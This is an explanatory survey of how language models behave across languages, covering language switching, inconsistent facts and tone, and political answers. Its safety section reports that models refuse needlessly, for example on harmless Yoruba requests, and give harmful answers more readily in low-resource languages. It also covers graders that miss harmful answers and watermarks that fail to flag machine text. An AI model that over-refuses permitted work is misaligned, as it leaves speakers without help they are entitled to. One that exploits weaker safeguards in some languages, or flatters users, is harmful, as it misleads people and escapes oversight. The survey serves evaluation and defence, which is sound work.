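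Comparing matched models is still the right design for the benchmark data. Uppadhyay and colleagues included two Qwen models, from a Chinese developer, but measured only similarity to English. Measuring similarity to both English and Chinese in pairs like LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 would show whether English has a special role or whether scores follow similarity to whichever language dominated training.

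## Changes of language, fact and tone between languages

A model can answer a Kazakh question correctly but in English, which may make the answer useless to the person who asked. It can also give different facts in different languages, or comment on the same business plan more warmly in Hindi than in Russian. Accuracy scores do not reflect most of these differences.

### Staying within the genus

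Mitrović and colleagues asked whether a model that abandons the language of a question at least moves to a closely related one. They reanalysed the MultiQ answers, sorting the 137 languages into 47 genera and 21 families. They also added Apertus 8B, an open model whose training text covers about 1,800 languages. Their fidelity score is the share of prompts *p* whose genus G matches the genus of the answer:

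fidelity = |{p : G_p = G_LLM(p)}| / |{p}|

Suppose a model answers a German question in German, a Galician question in Portuguese, and both a Swedish and a Kazakh question in English. The first three answers are in languages from the same genus as the question, so the score is 75%, although only the German answer is in the right language.

| Model | Answers in the prompt's genus | Correct answers kept within a genus | Correct answers kept across genera |
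|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.3 | 88.9 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.1 | 82.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 27.9 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 70.5 | 84.1 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.9 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 | 88.8 | 41.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 92.3 | 90.4 | 60.6 |

Apertus is about the same size as Mistral 7B, so its higher fidelity probably comes from its broader training text. Apertus stayed within the genus half the time or less only in the Tano languages of West Africa and in Quechuan.

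The fidelity score does not directly answer the original question, because it also counts answers in exactly the right language. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MULTIQ* (Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of exact matches as 62.3% for Mistral, 60.6% for Mixtral, 50.4% for Qwen and 21.4% for the largest Llama 2. Subtracting these shares from the genus scores gives a rough estimate of how often answers that changed language stayed within the genus. About a third did for Mistral and Mixtral, compared with 41% for Qwen and 8% for Llama 2. These estimates include English answers to questions in other Germanic languages, which may account for most of Llama 2's share.

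Most of the other answers were in English. Llama 2 answered Turkic-language prompts in a Germanic language, mainly English, more than 80% of the time, and Mixtral also nearly always fell back on English. Qwen often switched to Chinese.

When the models answered in neither English nor the prompt's language, they often used a larger language from the same region. Holtermann and colleagues found that the models tended to answer Bhojpuri and Maithili questions in Hindi, Javanese ones in Indonesian and Luxembourgish ones in German. The languages in each of these pairs are related, but the models also answered Croatian questions mostly in Italian, which belongs to a different genus. They mostly answered Turkish prompts in Turkish but often answered Kazakh ones in English, although Turkish and Kazakh share a genus. Mitrović and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text matters more than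 ancestry.

### Whether knowledge carries over within a genus

The last two columns of the table address a different question: if a model answers correctly in one language, does it also answer correctly in another? The score for moving from genus g_i to genus g_t is

SwitchScore(g_i, g_t) = |Q_gi,gt| / |Q_gi|

Q_gi is the set of questions answered correctly in the first genus, and Q_gi,gt is the set answered correctly in both. If a model answers 80 questions correctly in Romance and 48 of these correctly in Slavic too, the score is 48/80, or 60%.

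For a single genus, the formula compares a set with itself, so the result is always 100%. The published scores of 83% to 90% must therefore come from comparing individual languages within each genus. The paper does not specify whether each language also counts as its own partner. If it does, a genus with *n* languages and a true carry-over rate of *r* would score

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With three languages and a true rate of 70%, the score would be 80%. A genus with only one language in the data, such as Javanese, Albanian or Armenian, would score 100% without providing any evidence.

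This inflation is probably too small to explain the whole gap. If a third of the genera had one language each and the rest had four, correcting for both problems would lower Mixtral's within-genus score from 83.6% to about 67%, still well above its 47.7% across genera.

The way the scores are averaged could matter more. For example, a model might answer 90% of questions correctly in every language of one genus and 30% in every language of another, with no knowledge shared between any of the languages. Out of 100 questions, a language in the first genus would have 90 correct answers, 81 of which would also be correct in a related language. In the second genus, the figures would be 30 and 9. Pooling the questions gives a score of 90/120 (75%) within genera but only 54/120 (45%) across them. This 30-point gap is as large as the smallest one in the study, but it arises only if the calculation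 pools questions instead of giving each genus equal weight. The paper does not specify which method it uses.

The detailed results also suggest that the score depends heavily on accuracy in the second language. When Llama 2 70B answered a question correctly in Javanese, it usually did so in Germanic languages too, but the reverse often did not hold. The advantage of staying within a genus is therefore plausible, but the study does not establish its size.

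MultiQ's translation and marking add some noise to its results. Native speakers of 19 languages judged 91.6% of its machine translations correct on average, but only 60% in Tagalog. GPT-4, which marked the answers, wrongly rejected between 13% and 39% of correct answers, depending on the model tested.

### Unwanted switching in newer models

Six of the seven models in the genus study date from 2023 or early 2024. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested five newer models, two of them open-weight (Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) and three commercial (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4). The models mostly used the requested language in short stories and conversations across 203 languages. A long-form test covered 141 languages, grouped by the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. All five models kept to the requested language almost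 perfectly in class 5 and did about equally well in classes 2 to 4. They differed clearly from one another only in the two lowest classes.

The models' descriptions of their own abilities were also unreliable. Llama 4 listed between 1 and 183 supported languages, depending on how the researchers worded the question. All five models could decline tasks they were unable to do, but they rarely did and usually produced faulty text instead.

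Mukherjee and colleagues point out that even a low error rate affects many people. GPT-4o answers in the right language 96% to 98% of the time on a standard test, and from this they estimate that ChatGPT gives more than 40 million wrong-language answers a day. That estimate is probably too high, because it applies the test's error rate to all of ChatGPT's queries, many of which are in English.

Failures are much more common in the least-resourced languages. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, a 2026 comparison of Hausa and Fongbe, found that GPT-4o Mini kept to Hausa in all of its Hausa texts, but kept to Fongbe, a language of Benin, in only 53% of its Fongbe texts. For a Gemini model, the figures were 89% for Hausa and 63% for Fongbe. GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, most often labelled the failed Fongbe texts as English, Yoruba or French. Yoruba is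 a distant relative spoken nearby, and French is Benin's official language, so region and colonial history explain these slips at least as well as ancestry does. Some of the Yoruba labels may also be GlotLID errors.

Models also insert stray words or characters into answers that are otherwise in the right language. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a translation test that included Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai.

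| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

They trace part of the problem to the last step of prediction, where the model multiplies its internal vector *h* by the vector *e* of each possible next token:

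score = ‖h‖ · ‖e‖ · cos(h, e)

The cosine measures how well a token fits, but the token's score also depends on the length of its vector, ‖e‖. Suppose a Korean token has a cosine of 0.50 and a length of 1.0, and a Chinese token has a cosine of 0.47 and a length of 1.1. The Chinese token scores higher, 0.517 to 0.50, although it fits less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the smaller scripts.

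At the points where Qwen3-8B risked switching languages, a token in the right language was among its three most probable choices 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small filter to block scripts that do not belong. In a larger Qwen3 model, the filter reduced the share of answers with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. It has to allow some mixing, because names such as "Python" belong in a Korean sentence. Vector length cannot explain mixing between English and Chinese, since both have long vectors.

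The effect of other triggers depends heavily on the model. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), adding irrelevant Hindi text to trivia questions made Llama 3.1 8B use Devanagari in 58.2% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 29 points. Four other small models used Devanagari in at most 1.2% of their answers.

### Reasoning in another language

Some of the problem has returned in models that reason at length before answering. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's results on school-level problems with its results on a mix of high-school and university problems.

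| Language | Reasoning in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

The model was more accurate on the harder problems because it stopped using the language it had been told to use. Forcing it to reason in Swahili had evidently kept it from showing most of its mathematical ability. A developer who rewards only correct answers in training will therefore also reward switching languages.

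These three languages belong to three different families, but the problem was not limited to small languages. The DeepSeek model also switched away from French, though it mostly stayed in Chinese and Russian. OLMo-3-7B stayed in Russian but not in Chinese. The affected languages varied by model, which suggests that the mix of training data matters more than a language's family or its overall resource level.

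A model can also reason in one language and answer in another. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic, yet at the hardest level it gave at least 90% of its final answers in the right language for each of the eight languages. This is a reasonable compromise for most users, although anyone who wants to check the reasoning has to read English.

### Different facts in different languages

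If a question has a single answer, a model that contradicts itself between languages must be wrong in at least one of them. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested models on about 88,000 factual questions in six languages. Claude 3 Sonnet's German answers conflicted with its English ones for 20.6% of questions, and its Hindi answers did so for 43.5%. For XGLM, a smaller open model, the figures were 38.7% and 57.5%.

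Inconsistency partly reflects low accuracy. As *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, a model that is always right is also always consistent. If a model's errors in two languages are independent and its wrong answers never match, 90% accuracy in each language means its answers agree on 81% of questions. At 60% accuracy, agreement falls to 36%. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to look separately at questions the model gets right in both languages, in one, or in neither.

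*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead uses a one-directional measure, which is the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in the other language. If a model is right about 80 claims in English and 60 of those in Swahili, its score is 75%. The measure gives no credit for making the same mistake in both languages, but the score still falls when the model is simply weaker in Swahili.

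Arora and colleagues also tested how facts spread between languages. They invented thousands of people, places and things, trained a model on facts about them in one language, and asked about them in another. Conflicting answers were least common between English and German, more common between English and Hindi in Latin letters, and most common when the Hindi was in Devanagari. The difference between the two Hindi results suggests that script matters, which fits the later evidence that facts carry over poorly between scripts. In their view, a model answers consistently in distant languages mainly when its training text contains the same fact in both.

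Newer models still have the problem to varying degrees. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that larger models answer more everyday questions correctly, but that several with over 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) collected repeated answers from four open-weight models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and found systematic differences between languages. Repetition matters because a model can also contradict itself when asked the same question twice in one language.

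When *SWORD* (2026) presented models with slightly falsified facts, the answers of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo split by language into a Western and an Asian group, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly grouped. The study calls these groups language families, but Asia contains many language families.

Training can reduce the inconsistency. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy but not the best consistency. A method that directly favours answers that match across languages gave the largest gain in consistency, but the gain disappeared when the model wrote its answers freely. Reinforcement learning with rewards pooled across languages carried over best to free answers and to languages outside the training set.

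### Information and empathy in longer answers

Long answers can differ without contradicting each other. For *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) put 150 factual questions to 12 models in 30 languages and translated the answers into English. Another model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the claims in the English answer. The score combines precision P, the share of claims in the translated answer that the English answer supports, with recall R, the share of English claims that the translated answer supports:

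F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall matters because a short, vague answer can be fully consistent with the English one and still leave most of it out. Llama 3 8B used 365 words to explain Mendel's laws of inheritance in English. Its Hindi answer was 85 words long in translation, and some of it was false.

The researchers also translated 100 messages from people seeking emotional support. Three classifiers checked whether each reply expressed emotion, showed understanding and asked about the person's feelings. A reply counted as consistent only if all three results matched those for the English reply.

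| Model | Information: Romance | Slavic | Indic | Dravidian | Empathy: Romance | Slavic | Indic | Dravidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
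| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Indic languages such as Hindi are Indo-European, like the Romance and Slavic ones, but their scores are much closer to those of the unrelated Dravidian languages. Training coverage explains the scores better than language family does. Aya Expanse 8B's average information score was 0.56 in the languages its developers had trained it on and 0.09 in the others.

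The scores somewhat overstate the inconsistency, because just translating an English answer into another language and back lowers the information score to between 0.86 and 0.94. Gupta and colleagues also do not report how much two English answers to the same question would differ. The empathy scores are even less certain, because nobody checked whether translation preserved the tone.

Some of these differences are in the quality of the answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that open-ended answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model graded the answers, so the researchers checked it for language bias by translating some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally in English still scored higher, so the gap came from the content.

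### Warmth, rigour and political opinions

The largest study of tone in real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. Anthropic then arranged values that tended to occur together along four scales, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

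| Scale | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour, and praised users' ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

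These differences do not correspond to language family. Hindi and Russian are both Indo-European but are at opposite ends of the warmth scale, and Hindi is closest to Arabic, an Afro-Asiatic language. Resource level does not obviously explain the pattern either, since Joshi and colleagues put Hindi and Russian in the same class, although that class is broad.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the study's four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 translated conversations but could not rule it out. If Sonnet labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, some of the measured difference comes from the labelling.

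Models differ more sharply on political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals, in each of Switzerland's four national languages.

| Model | Yes in Romansh | Yes in Italian | Yes in French | Yes in German | Same answer in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 82% | 38% | 19% | 17% | 50.0% |
| Llama | 58% | 94% | 54% | 65% | 58.3% |
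| Command A | 54% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek | 58% | 56% | 60% | 54% | 81.2% |
| Grok | 13% | 10% | 17% | 6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen | 46% | 51% | 52% | 45% | 83.3% |
| Claude | 48% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 46% | 48% | 48% | 97.9% |

Grok answered no to nearly everything, which makes its consistency less impressive. Random answers with Grok's shares of yes and no would match in all four languages on 61% of the votes, while random answers with Qwen's shares would match on 12%. Mistral's 82% in Romansh is also uncertain, because it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no would lower the figure to about 48%.

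The two inconsistent models, Mistral and Llama, do not divide the languages by family. French, Italian and Romansh are Romance languages and German is Germanic, but Mistral's answers in French resemble its answers in German, and for Llama, Italian is the exception.

### Faults and fitting differences

Some of these differences are faults by any standard. Someone who asks a question in Fongbe and gets an answer in French has not received what they asked for. A historical date should not change with the language of the question, and a Hindi answer should not leave out most of the science in the English one.

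Tone is harder to judge, because languages have different norms of politeness. A reply that sounds suitably direct in Dutch may sound rude in Hindi, so using the same tone in every language would serve some speakers badly. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how much of the variation is desirable, and that its guidelines for Claude do not specify how values should vary by language.

A practical test is whether the difference changes what the user learns or only how the model phrases it. If Claude points out the same three weaknesses in a business plan to a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker, but more gently in Hindi, the difference may just be politeness. Politeness does not justify leaving out one of the weaknesses in Hindi. Anthropic's scales cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure which values a reply expresses, not whether the advice was equally complete.

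Mistral's swings between languages are unlikely to come from imitating regional differences in opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, and a model could in principle reflect the views of each region, but Mistral's yes rates in the two languages are almost the same. Even accurate imitation would be questionable, since a voter in Geneva who asks for advice in French has not asked for the region's views.

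Language is a crude guide to culture. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, and a Hindi speaker may live in Delhi or London. Users can ask for blunt or gentle feedback, but only if they know the default differs between languages. Researchers could show bilingual people both versions of an answer to learn which differences speakers want. Anthropic proposes asking users directly how these differences affect their trust and decisions.

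## Safety protections across languages

Developers train models to refuse help with crime, violence or weapons and to answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In a language the training barely covered, a model may give a harmful answer that it would withhold in English, or refuse a harmless question that it would answer in English. The first problem has been known since 2023. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts that one team found that year that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in languages with little text, and another found that harmful answers were more likely in those languages. Newer models differ widely in how much of this gap remains.

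### Why refusals carry over incompletely

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly during post-training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and when it is, it covers only a few languages with plenty of text. Training in those languages does not reliably make models safe in the rest. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model whose safety training used only high-resource languages still gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the requests in one multilingual test.

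Another possible cause is that models understand requests less well in these languages and so miss that they are harmful. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this on three small open-weight models. They averaged the models' internal vectors for harmful requests (μ_H) and for harmless ones (μ_N) in ten high-resource languages. They then scored the vector *h* of any new request by how far it points from the harmless average towards the harmful one:

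score = h · (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore had usable information about harm even where they failed to refuse. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in English. Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score is above 5, and harmful requests average 7 in English and 4 in Amharic. If harmless requests average 1 in both languages, the score still separates the two kinds, but the model refuses few of the harmful requests in Amharic. Poor understanding explains only part of the gap, and the rest arises because the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

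### Refusals in open-weight models

Aziz and colleagues measured refusals in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused in the six low-resource languages.

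| Language | Family | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Gemma 2 9B: harmful | Gemma 2 9B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | 22.9 | 9.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 | 86.2 | 1.0 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | 43.5 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 72.7 | 14.4 |
| Burmese | Sino-Tibetan | 29.5 | 8.4 | 40.2 | 8.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |
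| Khmer | Austroasiatic | 31.1 | 7.0 | 44.8 | 5.2 | 74.3 | 5.4 |
| Sinhala | Indo-European | 41.4 | 11.6 | 40.9 | 4.8 | 67.0 | 5.8 |

Yoruba speakers fare worst on both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Qwen refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones. Gemma was much safer overall but refused 30.4% of harmless requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.0% in Swahili.

These figures measure how often models refuse, which is not a direct measure of harm. A model that does not refuse a request in Amharic may produce useless nonsense, so the danger is probably smaller than the refusal rates suggest. GPT-4o mini classified the answers, and its labels matched human judgments in 92.5% of a sample of 600. It more often mislabelled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse.

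Language family does not explain the pattern. Sinhala, the only Indo-European language in the table, has no consistent advantage, and the order of the two Niger-Congo languages reverses between Qwen and Gemma. Script seems to matter less than resource level. Seven of the ten high-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, and none of the seven medium-resource languages does. Yet refusals fall by only 9 points between these groups. They fall by another 35 points in the low-resource group, even though it includes Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet.

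*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) supports the same conclusion. An older Qwen model gave harmful answers far more often in Tajik than in Belarusian. Both languages are Indo-European and use Cyrillic, but Belarusian is better resourced. However, Belarusian is closely related to Russian, so it may benefit from Russian safety training as well as from its own text. Neither study estimates the effects of language family, script and resource level separately.

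In four West African languages, *LSR* (2026) found refusal rates between 35% and 55% for harmful requests, against about 90% in English.

### Commercial models

Results are less uniform in commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five families with 315 requests in each of ten languages. They ran most models at four settings that control how much the answers vary, which gave 61 configurations. Sending each request ten times to each configuration produced 1.9 million answers.

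| Models | Harmful answers, all languages | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | none |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Grok, by contrast, gave harmful answers to more requests in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). Failure to understand the Bengali requests does not account for this difference, since Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of its answers.

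The reversal comes mostly from a few models. Of the 22 configurations that did worst in English, 20 are Grok or DeepSeek, and at four settings per model, those 20 represent only about five models. The result also depends on the test. On a second set of requests, eight GPT configurations also did worst in English, while eight of the Grok configurations no longer did. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal.

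They also tried to separate a model's general safety from the effects of the language and of the particular request. In their statistical model, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ_j is how safe model *j* is in general and δ_jL is its added strength or weakness in language *L*. β_i is how hard request *i* is to handle safely, γ_L is the difficulty of the language, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of that request in that language. α_i is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If α_i is 1 and the rest of the bracket comes to 3 in English, the chance of a safe answer is 95%. An extra difficulty of 1 in Javanese lowers it to 88%, which more than doubles the share of harmful answers, from 5% to 12%.

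After allowing for the overall effect of each language, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17% to 27% for the other seven languages. These requests more often concerned physical crimes, such as theft, than abstract harms, such as discrimination. Models also gave less consistent answers across the ten attempts in low-resource languages, so testing each request only once can easily miss a failure.

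Some of the difficulty came from translation errors in the test. Native speakers found problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the worst errors produced some of the most extreme τ values.

Developers' own tests suggest a small gap in well-resourced languages. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without the instructions its consumer app adds, the model gave harmless answers to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. With those instructions, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%. These rates pool all seven languages, so the model could be weaker in one of them without it being visible in the results.

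*Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. All seven are in the top two resource classes of Joshi and colleagues, where even the small open-weight models did fairly well. So for languages like Hindi and Korean, the gap has probably almost closed in the strongest models. For Amharic or Yoruba, the evidence comes from much weaker models. Swahili and Javanese are somewhat better covered, but Zhang and colleagues' sample includes small models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and all the developers have since released newer models.

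### Automated graders and filters

Most of these results depend on a language model to grade the answers, and such graders also perform unevenly across languages. Nine government bodies, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, compared one such grader with human reviewers in the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages.

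The grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on at most 5%. The amount of text available in a language does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. The most common problem was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The grader often accepted these answers.

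Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. The automated grader's errors in Japanese and Telugu were about as large as that gap, so relying on it alone could have hidden a real gap or produced a false one. On privacy, the best-scoring other language beat English by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. Vij and colleagues ran each language only once for the main results, and most languages had few reviewers.

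They also found that models refused less directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat refusal can seem impolite. Indirect refusals may be harder for a grader to recognise.

Commercial products add filters that screen requests and answers separately from the model. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether weaker protection outside English comes from the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing each on its own. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 are for the model without its real-time filters, so they cannot show whether those filters work equally well in Hindi and English.

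### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that lets a detector identify the text as machine-written. Many schemes use a secret key to pick out part of the vocabulary before each token and make the model slightly more likely to choose from that part. The detector scores each text and flags those above a threshold. If detection works less well in some languages, their speakers have less protection from machine-written text passed off as human.

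In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking schemes on three open-weight models in 11 languages. They set one detection threshold for all languages, so that at most 1% of unwatermarked model output would trigger a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts from one of the models, Mistral NeMo 12B, that the detector caught. The base version continued translated sentences, while the instruction-tuned version answered prompts written by native speakers.

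| Scheme | Base: average | Base: worst language | Instruction-tuned: average | Instruction-tuned: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 100.0 | 99.8 | 90.5 | 78.2 |
| KGW | 99.2 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 38.6 |
| EXPEdit | 99.9 | 99.6 | 57.7 | 23.8 |
| DIP | 97.5 | 93.8 | 45.5 | 26.4 |
| Unigram | 86.8 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 2.2 |
| XSIR | 78.4 | 67.2 | 26.6 | 8.8 |

Watermark detection was weaker and less equal across languages in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people mostly use. The language with the worst detection varied with the watermarking scheme and the model, and it could be a major one. With XSIR on the base Qwen model, the detector caught 82% of watermarked Hindi texts but only 17% of English ones.

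To find out whether the differences follow language family, Nemecek and colleagues measured the inequality between detection rates as

GE₂ = ½ (standard deviation / mean)²

This measure splits exactly into differences between families and differences within them. The eight "families", some of which are really branches of Indo-European, are Germanic (English and Dutch), Romance (French, Spanish and Portuguese), and six groups with one language each. A group with one language has no internal differences, so everything unusual about Turkish or Japanese counts as a difference between families.

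Even a random grouping therefore attributes most of the inequality to family. With *k* groups and *n* languages, the expected share is

(k − 1) / (n − 1) = 7/10 = 70%

The measured share averaged 89.4% for base models and 88.1% for instruction-tuned ones. Nemecek and colleagues compared these averages with those from all 4,620 ways of dividing the languages into groups of the same sizes, and few divisions produced shares that high (p = 0.009 and 0.033 after correction for multiple tests). Differences in the quality of watermarked text did not reliably follow language family.

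The detection result is real but limited, because only Germanic and Romance include more than one language. The test shows that English resembles Dutch, and that French, Spanish and Portuguese resemble one another. It cannot show that Turkish represents Turkic languages or that Hindi represents Indic ones, as Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that family always captured more of the inequality than script did. This was inevitable because each of their families uses a single script, so grouping by family only subdivides the script groups.

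Their own analysis suggests that how reliably the model stayed in the language of the prompt was a more direct cause than ancestry. Detection depended mostly on this for three schemes on base models. Using one threshold everywhere also caused part of the failure. On the base Gemma model, the Unigram scheme detected no watermarked text in any language with the shared threshold, but detected 79.9% on average with separate thresholds.

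### Promises to test more languages

In February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that leading AI companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing. The Forum describes the testing commitment as developing evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Indian developers Sarvam and Soket joined the global companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

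In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the promise on testing as the first of its kind but note that it is nonbinding. As reported, it also covers testing but not results, so a company could keep it and still release a model that is unsafe in Amharic.

In a non-binding brief from July 2026, the Forum recommends how to test whether models help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for a second group and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. Developers would choose the priority languages based on the number of speakers, the diversity of language families and scripts, and the likely locations of attackers.

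The Forum also wants native speakers with technical expertise to write and grade the tests, though it admits such people are scarce. It advises developers to check automated graders separately in each language and to report results by language instead of as one total. Anthropic's pooled figures for Opus 5, published later that month, are the kind of total the Forum advises against, although they cover a wider range of harms than the brief does.

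The government bodies behind the joint test say they will continue to work together, and they recommend that developers test models in the languages of the countries where they release them. They did not disclose which results came from Mistral Large and which from Gemma 2, so a buyer cannot use the test to choose between the two.

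## Cost, access and harm to speakers

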